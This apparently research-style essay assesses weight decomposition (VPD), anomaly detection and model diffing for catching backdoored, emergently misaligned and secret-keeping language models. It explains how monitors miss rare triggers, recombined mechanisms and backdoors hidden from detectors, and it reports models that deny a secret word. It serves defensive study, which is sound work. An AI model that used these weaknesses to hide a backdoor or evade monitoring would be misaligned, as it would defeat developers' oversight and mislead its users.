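Backdoors usually depend on distinctive words, which makes them fairly easy to spot. It is harder to detect when a model uses a different method to answer an ordinary question. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built a test for this in 2023 using what it calls quirky language models. It fine-tuned them to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't always show which method the model used.

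Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this task harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. A detector could do well on the original task just by flagging inputs without the name "Alice", so they gave each character 16 different names. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They were then tested on finding Bob-like cases among hard questions with names not used in training. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

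The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Perfect detection gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average AUROC over many detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Judging a city's population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
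| Judging sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic, where the best detectors scored 1.000, but was unreliable elsewhere. Llama had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on the population and sentiment tasks, so there was a difference to detect. In an interim report, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. It found that detection worked well when Alice and Bob prompts produced clearly separated activations, and that the two sets of activations were closer together in Llama.

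Most detectors in the study had an average AUROC between 0.64 and 0.85 across tasks, which limits their use for raising alarms. If normal and abnormal scores both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 9% of abnormal cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 20%.

Two of the detectors are directly relevant to parameter decomposition. One counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted data, much as a component monitor would count unexpected subcomponents. It averaged 0.737 on Llama. The other used a standard statistical measure of how far the raw activations lie from their usual values. It averaged 0.741, and the two succeeded and failed on nearly the same cases (correlation 0.99), so splitting the activations into features added almost nothing. But the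 autoencoders were trained on the original model, so they may have lacked features for what fine-tuning added.

The other detector estimated how much ablating each attention head would change the model's choice between "yes" and "no", which is closer to causal importance. The best version did about as well as the best activation detector on Mistral (0.850 compared with 0.846) and worse on Llama (0.730 compared with 0.762). It sometimes scored modestly above chance where activation detectors failed completely, which suggests that causal measures contain some extra information. But simply combining the two kinds of measurement didn't improve the results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise found that no mechanistic method consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

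These results are a reason for caution about component monitors, although subcomponents are much finer-grained than attention heads and might separate Alice's method from Bob's more clearly. Any test of a component monitor should include the simple activation measure as a baseline.

A newer method gives more reason to look for anomalies through the weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) samples weights near those of the trained model and measures how closely the model's behaviour on a new input is tied to its behaviour on a small set of trusted examples. If the two depend on the same mechanisms, changes to the weights should tend to affect both. The method averaged 0.93 on a standard score for defences across seven backdoor attacks on image models and four datasets, while the next best averaged 0.83. It also clearly outperformed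 other methods on several language-model backdoors, including some in models trained to hide them from detectors. The method doesn't split the weights into components, so a component monitor would have to offer something more, such as an explanation of each alarm.

### Rare, recombined and missing mechanisms

A monitor that flags unusual behaviour may flag behaviour that is safe. Christiano gives the example of a model that guards a diamond. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, and the model then stops one with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the monitor may flag the defence as strongly as it would flag tampering with the cameras. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum argued that this is the typical important case, because people will often want an AI to do good things for unusual reasons.

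In the population task, every correct answer to the easy questions was "true", and none was for the hard ones. The detectors therefore registered even normal behaviour as unusual, which may help explain why they failed on Llama, though they did well on Mistral.

Christiano's simplest reply is to have people examine the unusual cases instead of blocking them automatically. He also suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, whereas if a robber fakes them, each has a separate cause. A monitor could distinguish these cases by checking whether the explanations of the two readings meet at a common point. That requires knowing how the mechanisms connect, which a list of active subcomponents doesn't show. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace rough connections between subcomponents on individual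 prompts, but they say these traces don't fully explain the computation.

The reverse problem is harmful behaviour that the monitor treats as normal because the trusted data already contained it. Christiano proposes assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases, and flagging any output that depends on reasons rare enough to fall within that share. If three reasons account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of normal cases and ε is 1%, the monitor flags every output that depends on the third reason, even if that reason is harmless. A larger ε gives more protection but causes more false alarms.

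Harmful behaviour might also combine only ordinary mechanisms in a new way. A model could lie using the same factual knowledge and skill at writing plausible sentences that it uses to write fiction, so every subcomponent involved would be familiar. Christiano accepts that honest and deceptive answers may involve the same parts of a model, but hopes that a good enough explanation would still distinguish them.

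A monitor could look for unusual pairs of subcomponents, but this makes the false-alarm problem much worse, because many harmless pairs would be missing from any reasonable set of trusted text. The four-layer model's roughly 10,000 subcomponents form 50 million pairs, and the 205 it needs at a typical token form nearly 21,000. Grouping subcomponents into larger components first would leave fewer combinations to track, but Bushnaq and colleagues' grouping procedure considers only subcomponents that the model needs at the same token, so it can't recognise a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens.

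A mechanism that is never active on the text used for the decomposition may have no component of its own. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that nobody else is likely to use. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a test in which an autoencoder's score for detecting concepts fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the share of examples containing the concept fell from 50% to 1%. VPD's predictor of causal importance may fail in the same way, since it was never trained on a case in which the backdoor's weights mattered.

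Those weights must still be somewhere, because the subcomponents and the Δ component add up to the whole matrix. They could be in Δ, spread over subcomponents with other functions, or in some of the roughly 29,000 slots that VPD counts as unused. A monitor could therefore measure how strongly Δ and the unused slots respond to each input. It could also rerun the model without them and compare the outputs, which would test their importance directly instead of relying on the predictor. Neither check would reveal what the missing mechanism does, and both would fail if ordinary subcomponents had absorbed the backdoor. If fine-tuning planted the mechanism and the original model is available, subtracting the original weights avoids part of the problem, because the difference contains the change even if nobody has text that triggers it.

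## Can weight components show what fine-tuning added?

The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning contains everything that fine-tuning did to the model, but after full fine-tuning it consists of one small number for every weight. An auditor who wants to know what the model learned has to split it into parts that people can recognise.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two ways to identify what fine-tuning added. One describes each training update in terms of existing subcomponents, and the other decomposes only the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. They leave both to future work and report no experiments on either. The practical evidence comes from researchers who compared fine-tuned models with their originals using neurons, small adapters or whole task vectors.

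### An update in terms of existing parts

A subcomponent UVᵀ is itself a direction in which the weights could change, so we can project any update onto it. Take a small matrix

W = 2e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). One subcomponent doubles the first input and writes it to the first output, and the other copies the second input to the second output. Suppose fine-tuning adds

D = −e₁e₁ᵀ + 0.5e₂e₁ᵀ

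The −e₁e₁ᵀ term halves the strength of the 2e₁e₁ᵀ subcomponent. The e₂e₂ᵀ subcomponent is unchanged. The 0.5e₂e₁ᵀ term adds a connection from the first input to the second output, which the original matrix lacked. The squared size of D (the sum of its squared entries) is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Existing subcomponents explain 1 of this, or 80%.

The other 20% could matter more, because the percentage measures how much of the change is familiar, not how much is harmless. If e₁ represented a request for a weapon design and the second output led the model to comply, the new connection would be the one thing a reviewer needed to know about.

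Subcomponents overlap in practice, which complicated Christensen and Smith's edits. The overlap would also make us count some changes twice if we projected onto subcomponents one at a time. Solving for all the coefficients together avoids this double counting.

The calculation is simple for a single token. If x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss at its output, the gradient for the weights is gxᵀ, and its overlap with UVᵀ is

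(g·U)(V·x)

Here g·U is how much the loss would change if the subcomponent's output increased. Training therefore strengthens or weakens a subcomponent directly only on text where it activates and its output affects the loss. A developer could log these products for every batch and later trace a suspicious change to the data that caused it. Common optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the log should instead use each subcomponent's coefficient in the actual weight update. These coefficients add up over training to the coefficients of the final weight difference. The log would also show when training strengthened a subcomponent and later weakened it, which the final difference would miss.

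The descriptions can only be as accurate as the labels. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label each subcomponent in about eight words, based on up to 30 examples of text that activates it in the original model. After heavy fine-tuning, a subcomponent may receive different inputs, and later layers may use its output differently, so an auditor would have to check the labels again.

### What chance alone would explain

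An auditor also needs to know what percentage of the fine-tuning change the subcomponents would explain if they were unrelated to it. In the four-layer model, the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use would on average explain about 0.04% (10,000 / 28,000,000) of a random change to the 28 million decomposed weights, so even 4% would be about a hundred times what is expected by chance.

But random changes are too weak a baseline. Every update to a matrix is built from the inputs it receives, and the subcomponents' read directions also have to match such inputs. Rank-one matrices built from typical inputs and gradients would probably explain far more than 0.04% without corresponding to any mechanism. A fair test would compare the subcomponents with an equal number of these matrices.

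Bushnaq and colleagues also want to identify when an update modifies a subcomponent, and allowing modifications makes the description much more flexible. In the small example, we called 0.5e₂e₁ᵀ a new connection. We could also say that one subcomponent's write direction moved from (2, 0) to (1, 0.5), or that the other's read direction moved from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). All three descriptions give the same final matrix.

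The four-layer model has about 415 subcomponents in use per matrix, on average. In a 768-by-768 matrix, changing the strengths of 415 subcomponents could explain only 0.07% of a random update. If we may also change their read and write directions freely, the share rises to

1 − (1 − 415/768)² ≈ 79%

provided that none of the directions is redundant. So a finding that fine-tuning "mostly modified existing mechanisms" would mean very little unless the modifications were small or few.

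Decomposing the difference by itself avoids this bookkeeping. One natural way would be to keep the original weights switched on and let VPD's masks act only on the parts of D. Setting every mask to 0 would give the original model, and setting every mask to 1 would give the fine-tuned one. A part would be causally important on a token if the fine-tuned model's prediction there depended on it. We would not have to decompose the original model first, which should save a great deal of computation, although training would still need text on which the learned behaviour appears.

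The benefit depends on how the model was fine-tuned. A rank-one LoRA changes each matrix by a single rank-one part, which can't be split further. Full fine-tuning or a higher-rank LoRA produces a weight difference that we can split in many ways, and VPD's tests might pick out a better split than singular value decomposition does.

### Sixty-eight adapters and an AI auditor

A fine-tuned model can also be compared with its original neuron by neuron, without any decomposition. Shone and Dunlap tried this on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, which OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes as a model becoming malicious on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on bad advice about a narrow one. A third group acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which one model passes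 a tendency to another through training data that looks harmless. 新浪网's *没人教AI会自己偷偷学坏，潜意识学习威胁网络安全* (2026) reports that Anthropic described this effect in *Nature*.

Shone and Dunlap interpret each neuron's write vector with the J-lens, which links what a neuron writes to words the model might say. Anthropic introduced the tool in July 2026, according to 凤凰网. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This is encouraging for describing updates in terms of existing subcomponents, which would be of little use if fine-tuning mostly built new mechanisms.

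Shone and Dunlap set up a blind test to see whether this helps an auditor. The figures come from 凤凰网's account. The test used 68 LoRA adapters, 63 of them public and five trained for the study. Fifty-eight had a hidden behaviour, such as believing false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward, or making assumptions about the user's gender. The other ten were clean controls. In one group of adapters, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and denies the word even when someone guesses correctly.

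The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received a folder for each model but no information about how that model was trained. It audited each of the 58 flawed models three times with each set of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
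| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Steering added 21 percentage points, and neuron readings added another 14, or about eight of the 58 models. The larger gain therefore came from steering, which doesn't require explaining individual neurons. Repeated audits of the same model probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the results are closer to 58 independent cases than to 174. Across all 68 models, the auditor with neuron readings did better on 31 and worse on one, apparently compared with the auditor that had only outputs.

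A model's outputs can be insufficient to show what fine-tuning added. One model had learned to bring up Israeli cuisine only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. The readings therefore contained some information about the behaviour even without the trigger.

The percentages cover only models that had something to find. A developer would also need to know how often the auditor wrongly flags a clean model, and ten controls could give only a rough estimate. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, but it was given descriptions of each model's training, which makes grading much easier than auditing.

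Nobody has given the same auditor subcomponents instead of neurons. Subcomponents would also cover the attention matrices, which a LoRA may have changed, while those changes affect MLP neurons only indirectly. But for now neurons seem to me to have a decisive practical advantage, because they are available without decomposing the model, and these adapters modify models much larger than the one VPD has fully decomposed.

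### How small a harmful change can be

An auditor cannot assume that a dangerous change to a model's weights will be large. In emergent misalignment, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues describe it, models give stereotypically evil answers in many settings after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. In 2025 the same group had produced this effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. A rank-one adapter on one of that model's 5,120-by-13,824 MLP matrices has 18,944 trainable numbers, roughly one for every 780,000 weights in the model.

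A rank-one adapter has the form baᵀ, like a subcomponent, so it is about as simple as a weight difference can be, but interpreting it still takes work. The group also trained a version with nine rank-one adapters and studied when each was active and how it affected the answers. Six contributed to misalignment in general, and two mainly to misalignment on the subject of the training data.

This is evidence of what a decomposition could provide. Splitting a weight difference into rank-one parts gives an auditor manageable objects to study, and parts of the same update can differ in scope. But the adapters had this form because the researchers trained them that way. Full fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, and recovering equally clean parts from a full-rank difference would be a much harder test.

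Training a model on bad advice about one subject can make it malicious in general. Soligo and colleagues report that experts failed to predict this in a pre-registered survey. They find that models can learn just the narrow task, but that general malice appears to be a more stable and more efficient solution.

One explanation is that fine-tuning only strengthens something the model already contains. OpenAI's researchers found that several of the sparse autoencoder features whose activations rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice related to misaligned personas, and that changing these features changed the model's behaviour. Ideally, a log of training updates in terms of subcomponents would reveal this earlier, by showing that a batch of bad medical advice strengthens a subcomponent that was previously active on the speech of villains. Nobody has identified such a subcomponent, and the model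 that VPD decomposed may not have one, since it is barely coherent.

If fine-tuning mainly amplifies an existing tendency, its effect should be easy to reverse. A few hundred harmless examples are indeed enough to restore good behaviour in an emergently misaligned model, but the misalignment could return just as easily.

### Reading the change from activations

A simpler method dispenses with weights. Someone runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same unrelated text and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

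d = average of h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, and the average is over the first few tokens of many random texts. If the fine-tuning was narrow, adding a multiple of d to the model's activations often makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking might start to write about baking, even though none of the random texts mentioned it.

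Researchers have found these traces in models trained on false facts, models with emergent misalignment or a subliminally learned trait, and models that keep a secret word. They used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method needs only ordinary runs of the two models, so it takes far less compute than any decomposition and already works at a scale that VPD hasn't reached.

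The traces probably reflect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and nothing in the data penalises the push on other subjects. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data adds that penalty and removes most of the trace. Someone could do this to hide a behaviour or simply to train the model well.

Weight differences can reveal dormant behaviour that activation differences miss. If fine-tuning adds baᵀ to the weights and a matches only a secret trigger, the two models have identical activations on all other text, so d is zero, but the weight difference still contains baᵀ. The monitor in *Watch the Weights* could therefore catch backdoors without examples of their triggers.

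The auditor's success with the 2027 backdoor suggests that training in a dormant mechanism usually leaves some sign on ordinary text too. The case for examining weights is therefore strongest against a careful attacker, who may hide such signs, but most published model organisms were not built by careful attackers.

### Subtracting a backdoor

Someone who knows which change is harmful may be able to remove it and keep the rest of the fine-tuning. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tried this on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. An attacker had added a trigger to 3% of the fine-tuning images and mislabelled them. The resulting model classified ordinary images well but assigned nearly every image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

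TBAR is a form of task arithmetic that starts from the compromised model. It fine-tunes that model on 2,000 examples that contain the trigger, which strengthens the backdoor. It then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change, called the trigger vector, using a small validation set to choose the multiple. Unlike parameter decomposition, TBAR splits the model's change into only two pieces, the backdoor and everything else, and each piece can affect every weight in the image encoder.

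The table shows results for three kinds of trigger on ImageNet-1K, a standard image classification dataset. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies, using the 59.6% that CLIP scored before fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Share of fine-tuning's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small patch | 93.6% → 2.0% | 67.2% → 63.9% | 44% |
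| Noise over the whole image | 99.9% → 0% | 67.5% → 66.1% | 18% |
| A subtle warp | 99.9% → 0% | 67.6% → 65.8% | 23% |

Abdelraheem and colleagues report that TBAR keeps 96% of clean accuracy on average when the defender knows the attack. This is a good result, but the model had much of that accuracy before fine-tuning. With the patch trigger on ImageNet, the model keeps 95% of its accuracy but loses almost half of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Across all nine combinations of dataset and trigger, the loss ranges from 4% to 44% of the gain. For a developer who wants to remove only the harmful part of an update, the share of the gain lost matters more than the share of total accuracy kept.

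They also checked whether the two pieces work separately. They defined the clean piece as the total change from fine-tuning minus the scaled trigger vector. If the pieces are independent, a model with only the clean piece should agree with the full model on ordinary images, and a model with only the trigger piece should agree with it on images that contain the trigger. Disagreement was low over a broad range of scales for both pieces. Each piece therefore acts mainly on its own kind of input, which is what someone editing the weights needs, though either piece could still contain several mechanisms.

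A trigger vector estimated on ImageNet also worked against the same attack in models fine-tuned on two other datasets, including one where the attacker had chosen a different target class. The vector seems to capture something about how a model responds to the trigger that doesn't depend on which wrong answer it gives. In larger experiments on image captioning, TBAR did better than defences that fine-tune on clean data, and used less than 2% as much data.

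### When nobody knows the trigger

This assumes that the defender has images with the trigger. When the attack is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues first reconstruct a stand-in trigger from the compromised model, then apply TBAR to it. They report that this still removes the backdoor and keeps more than 90% of clean accuracy. The quality of the edit depends on how closely the stand-in imitates the real trigger.

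Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, show how such a search can work in image classifiers. They first try to identify the attacker's target class. For each class, they train a small LoRA towards that class and measure the update's size relative to the original weights and its cosine similarity to them. They reason that a model with a shortcut to one class already has weights that support it, so training towards that class should need a small, well-aligned update. They suspect the class whose update has the most unusual combination of small size and high alignment.

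They run this test once with real clean images and once with images synthesised from the model. Across 89 compromised models, the two versions agreed 70% of the time, and the class they agreed on was the true target in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, the method kept about two candidates, which included the true target 63% of the time. But the attackers had poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than the 3% in the CLIP experiments, and a weaker backdoor might be harder to detect.

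After identifying a suspect class, the researchers look for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. They add this patch to images with correct labels and train a LoRA to classify the patched images correctly. This works for compact triggers, but no small patch can reproduce a warp that affects the whole image, so for those triggers they fine-tune briefly on clean data instead.

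Neither step carries over easily to language models. A classifier has a fixed list of possible targets, while a chat model could have learned to do anything in response to its trigger. One can adjust the pixels of an image gradually towards a trigger, but a trigger in text might be a rare phrase, a date or a topic.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran into this problem in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the activations along a direction derived from six general questions, taken from an earlier Anthropic post on detecting sleeper agents. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

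Their motivating case is one where weight differences could be unusually helpful. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has stripped out the direction that makes the model refuse requests. Anyone could add a backdoor at the same time. If the uploader really did nothing but remove a refusal direction r of length one from what a matrix W writes, the difference should be

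D = −r(rᵀW)

This is a rank-one matrix with the same write direction r in every layer. An auditor with the original model could subtract its weights from the modified model's and look for anything else. A second substantial component in any matrix, or a different write direction, would need explaining. Many uploaders also fine-tune further for innocent reasons, so this check could more easily rule out other changes than show that a change was malicious.

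### Ordinary post-training changes many things at once

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests, write code, use tools and do much else. A model organism usually learns one unusual behaviour, often from examples that contain little else. Most of the successes above depend to some degree on this narrowness.

Anthropic compares this kind of work, known as model diffing, to the tools that show a programmer which 50 lines have changed in a million-line program. The comparison fits a narrow adapter well, but ordinary post-training changes practically every weight, and most of those changes are made for good reasons.

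Suppose post-training makes 1,000 orthogonal rank-one changes of equal size, and one is harmful. The harmful change makes up 0.1% of the squared weight difference. In a narrow model organism, the harmful change might make up nearly all of the squared difference, and an auditor who inspected only the largest part would find it.

When changes are equal in size, singular value decomposition also cannot distinguish the original changes from mixtures of them that add up to the same matrix. If one change concerned weapons and another recipes, both parts it returned could respond to both subjects. VPD could in principle do better because it also uses information about when the model needs each part. On text about recipes, the model would need only one part if the parts were the original changes, but two if they were mixtures. This is the best argument for applying VPD to a weight difference, and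 it is far more relevant to broad post-training than to the narrow adapters on which researchers have tested other methods.

There is some evidence that broad changes remain partly readable. Zhong and Raghunathan found intelligible directions in the weight differences of three ordinary chat models, including many for emoji in Qwen. But they described the directions that stood out, while auditors are usually looking for less obvious changes. Activation traces also disappear when training includes ordinary text, so a method may score well on narrow model organisms partly because they were trained carelessly.

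The same concern applies to the adapters in Shone and Dunlap's audit, because they include several of the types in which those traces appeared. A more realistic audit would hide one behaviour in a large, varied post-training run that included plenty of ordinary text. The auditor's 75% and the steering-based auditor's score would probably both fall, though it isn't obvious which would fall further.

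Subtracting one model's weights from another's also requires that the two models share a starting point. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, its neurons and directions have no particular correspondence with the old model's, so the difference between their weights is meaningless even when the matrices have the same shape. A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme has extended model diffing to models with different architectures, which have no weight difference to decompose.

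## Is a decomposition faithful enough to support a safety claim?

A developer might use a decomposition to support two very different claims. The first is that an edit worked, for example that a model no longer completes "import numpy as" with "np" but otherwise behaves as before. The developer can check this by running the edited model, and can use a relearning test to see whether the ability is really gone. The decomposition is used only to choose where to edit, so if it is inaccurate, the tests should reveal a bad edit and the developer has mostly lost time.

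The other claim is that no dangerous mechanism remains in the model. Behavioural tests alone can't establish this, because a dangerous mechanism may stay inactive during all of them. A decomposition can support the claim only if its parts cover everything the model can do and describe how the model actually does it. The parts must also be labelled correctly, and sometimes they aren't, as with the "German" subcomponent that also handled Italian.

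### What the needed parts reproduce

If VPD has found the model's mechanisms, the parts it marks as necessary at each token should reproduce the model's predictions by themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their four-layer model. They matched each result to the point in the original model's training when it had the same cross-entropy, and reported the fraction of total training compute used by then.

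| Parts left in the model | Cross-entropy (nats) | Equivalent share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, but not Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All subcomponents, each scaled by its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
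| Subcomponents with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The needed parts alone therefore perform about as well as the original model did after 8 to 12% of its training. This comparison makes the gap look larger than the losses do, because language models make most of their progress early in training. When cross-entropy rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the probability of the true next token falls to about 79% of its former value (as a geometric mean).

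The gap matters little to an editor, who subtracts a part from the original weights and leaves the rest in place, including whatever VPD failed to explain. But an auditor who studies only the needed parts is studying a weaker model. The average loss doesn't show which abilities are missing, and losing a rare but dangerous skill would hardly change it. The four-layer model is too weak to test for dangerous knowledge, but in a larger model one could run the needed parts alone on such a test and check whether the score drops.

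Other methods also leave large gaps. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure of this kind, 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced all 24 decomposed matrices, although the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

VPD's performance also varied less than that of transcoders when the test conditions changed. Some transcoders were trained to imitate MLPs using the original model's activations. When they received those same activations in testing, replacing all four MLPs raised cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 nats. When each transcoder instead received activations altered by the earlier transcoders, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5 nats. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 nats in both tests, and also when only one MLP was replaced at a time. This is good evidence that VPD's parts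 are pieces of the model's own computation, even if some pieces are missing.

### Searching for the worst ablation

Mechanistic faithfulness also requires that the model still works without any combination of the parts it doesn't need. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running the adversarial search on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, with more and more steps.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
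|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of about 8.1 nats (10.83 minus 2.71, assuming the original model's uncertainty matches its loss). After 160 steps, the search has produced a model far worse than this uniform one by ablating only what VPD classes as unnecessary.

Random ablations can miss this kind of failure. When the researchers kept the six subcomponents that seemed to explain "her" after "The princess lost" and ablated the others at random, the model still gave "her" a probability of 0.969. But four steps of the adversarial search destroyed the prediction.

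Bushnaq and colleagues would like VPD to be more robust, but they argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. When a network packs more circuits into a layer than it has neurons, the idle circuits still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some number, at random. These contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 in size (√10,000 × 0.01). An adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. A decomposition that had to withstand this attack would have to treat these circuits as necessary, even though none of them was doing anything useful on that input.

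To make such attacks harder, the search must use the same settings for every text in the batch. A circuit's noise may well be positive on one text and negative on another, so shared settings should mainly expose systematic faults. The search that produced the divergence of 40.2 already had this restriction, which makes noise a less convincing explanation. Noise could still explain the result, because the search could tune about 39,000 numbers to a batch of 65,536 tokens. Applying the same settings to new texts would test this. If the search had only exploited noise in the first batch, most of the damage should disappear.

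Bushnaq and colleagues propose, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should be robust to the ablations people would really make on the inputs they care about. In their example, an editor removes the parts a model uses for biology. Because the editor chooses these parts by subject, they are very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text. If the removed parts did match it, the model would misbehave on that text and few others. A systematic fault is more worrying because an ordinary edit could trigger it and change the model's behaviour on many inputs.

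This is a sensible standard for edits, which people can also test directly. It is too weak to show that nothing dangerous remains, because that requires combining explanations of many different inputs. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, a model with both sets should still give the right output on each. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. Without that property, even many correct explanations of individual prompts don't together explain the model.

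The practical standard also assumes that nobody is searching for the weak points. Training a model to avoid setting off a monitor built on the decomposition would be such a search, and it might find the rare combinations that an editor would never hit by accident.

### Interference in a trained model

The argument about noise comes from theoretical toy models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2026, gives evidence from a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The team rewrote the model as direct connections between units that people can interpret, such as input tokens, transcoder features and output tokens. This produced 331 million connections, over a hundred times the number of parameters. Because the connections all pass through a vector of only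 256 numbers, training can't set each one independently, and some are by-products of others.

One of these by-products appears when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token is "IN", and its strongest direct output connection promotes the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other connections usually outweigh it.

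The researchers estimated how much each connection changes the model's predictions on average. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. This supports Bushnaq and colleagues' argument, since a trained model evidently contains many connections that it hardly uses. However, these estimates vary continuously over about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between useful connections and interference. Among connections with moderate effects, helpful and harmful ones are mixed together. Without a clear cutoff, a robustness test can't simply exempt interference.

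Transformer Circuits Thread notes that connections between the parts found by APD and VPD will show similar interference. An auditor might find a strong connection between a part that recognises questions about weapons and a part that makes the model comply, but that connection could be harmless interference. Dismissing a real connection as interference would be more dangerous. The scores are averages over training text, so a connection that only matters after a secret trigger would score zero on any text without the trigger, and an auditor who discarded low-scoring connections could discard a backdoor.

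### Different runs find different parts

If the mechanisms VPD finds are real, running it again with a different random seed should find them again. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five more decompositions, changing only the seed. They matched each vector with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average similarity between runs | Average before training |
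|---|---|---|
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The parts found in different runs are far more similar than chance would predict, but they are not the same. Two rank-one matrices with a cosine similarity of 0.28 share only about 8% of their squared norm. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, are much more consistent across runs, with an average similarity of 0.81. That average falls to 0.44 when they are trained on the model's final output, as VPD is.

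Some disagreement between runs is harmless. For example, if a matrix passes two numbers along unchanged, one run might split it into e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, while another splits it along two axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both sums equal the same matrix and describe the same mechanism, but each part has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its best match. Vigouroux and Sharkey list this as one of five reasons why runs may differ. Others are more serious, such as training that stops too early, or parts that produce the right output through a different computation from the model's.

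Grouping subcomponents into components should remove harmless disagreement between runs, because the two parts in this example add up to the same matrix in both runs. But the average similarity between whole components was only 0.32. Either such splits explain little of the disagreement, or the grouping procedure often fails to group the right parts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune that procedure carefully.

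Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure that a single correct decomposition exists. There may be a range of equally faithful ones, in which case agreement between runs would matter less than faithfulness. Agreement would still matter for an audit, though. If an auditor reports that no part of the model is specific to deception, that might be true of only one run. Another run could divide the same weights differently and produce a part that is necessary mainly when the model deceives someone.

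An auditor could therefore decompose the model several times and compare the conclusions instead of the vectors. For the German edit, for example, the auditor could find the best German subcomponent in each run and check whether inverting it damages the same languages. If each run had an independent 50% chance of isolating a mechanism, all five of five runs would fail to isolate it only about 3% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because the runs share the same training text and objective.

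Targeted decomposition (tPD) seems more consistent. Vigouroux and Sharkey contrast the close agreement between their two tPD runs on the numpy and pandas prompts with the averages for full VPD. But two three-token prompts leave less room for disagreement, and tPD may merge parts that VPD keeps separate. The agreement makes an edit to "np" or "pd" more trustworthy, but it doesn't help determine what else the model contains.

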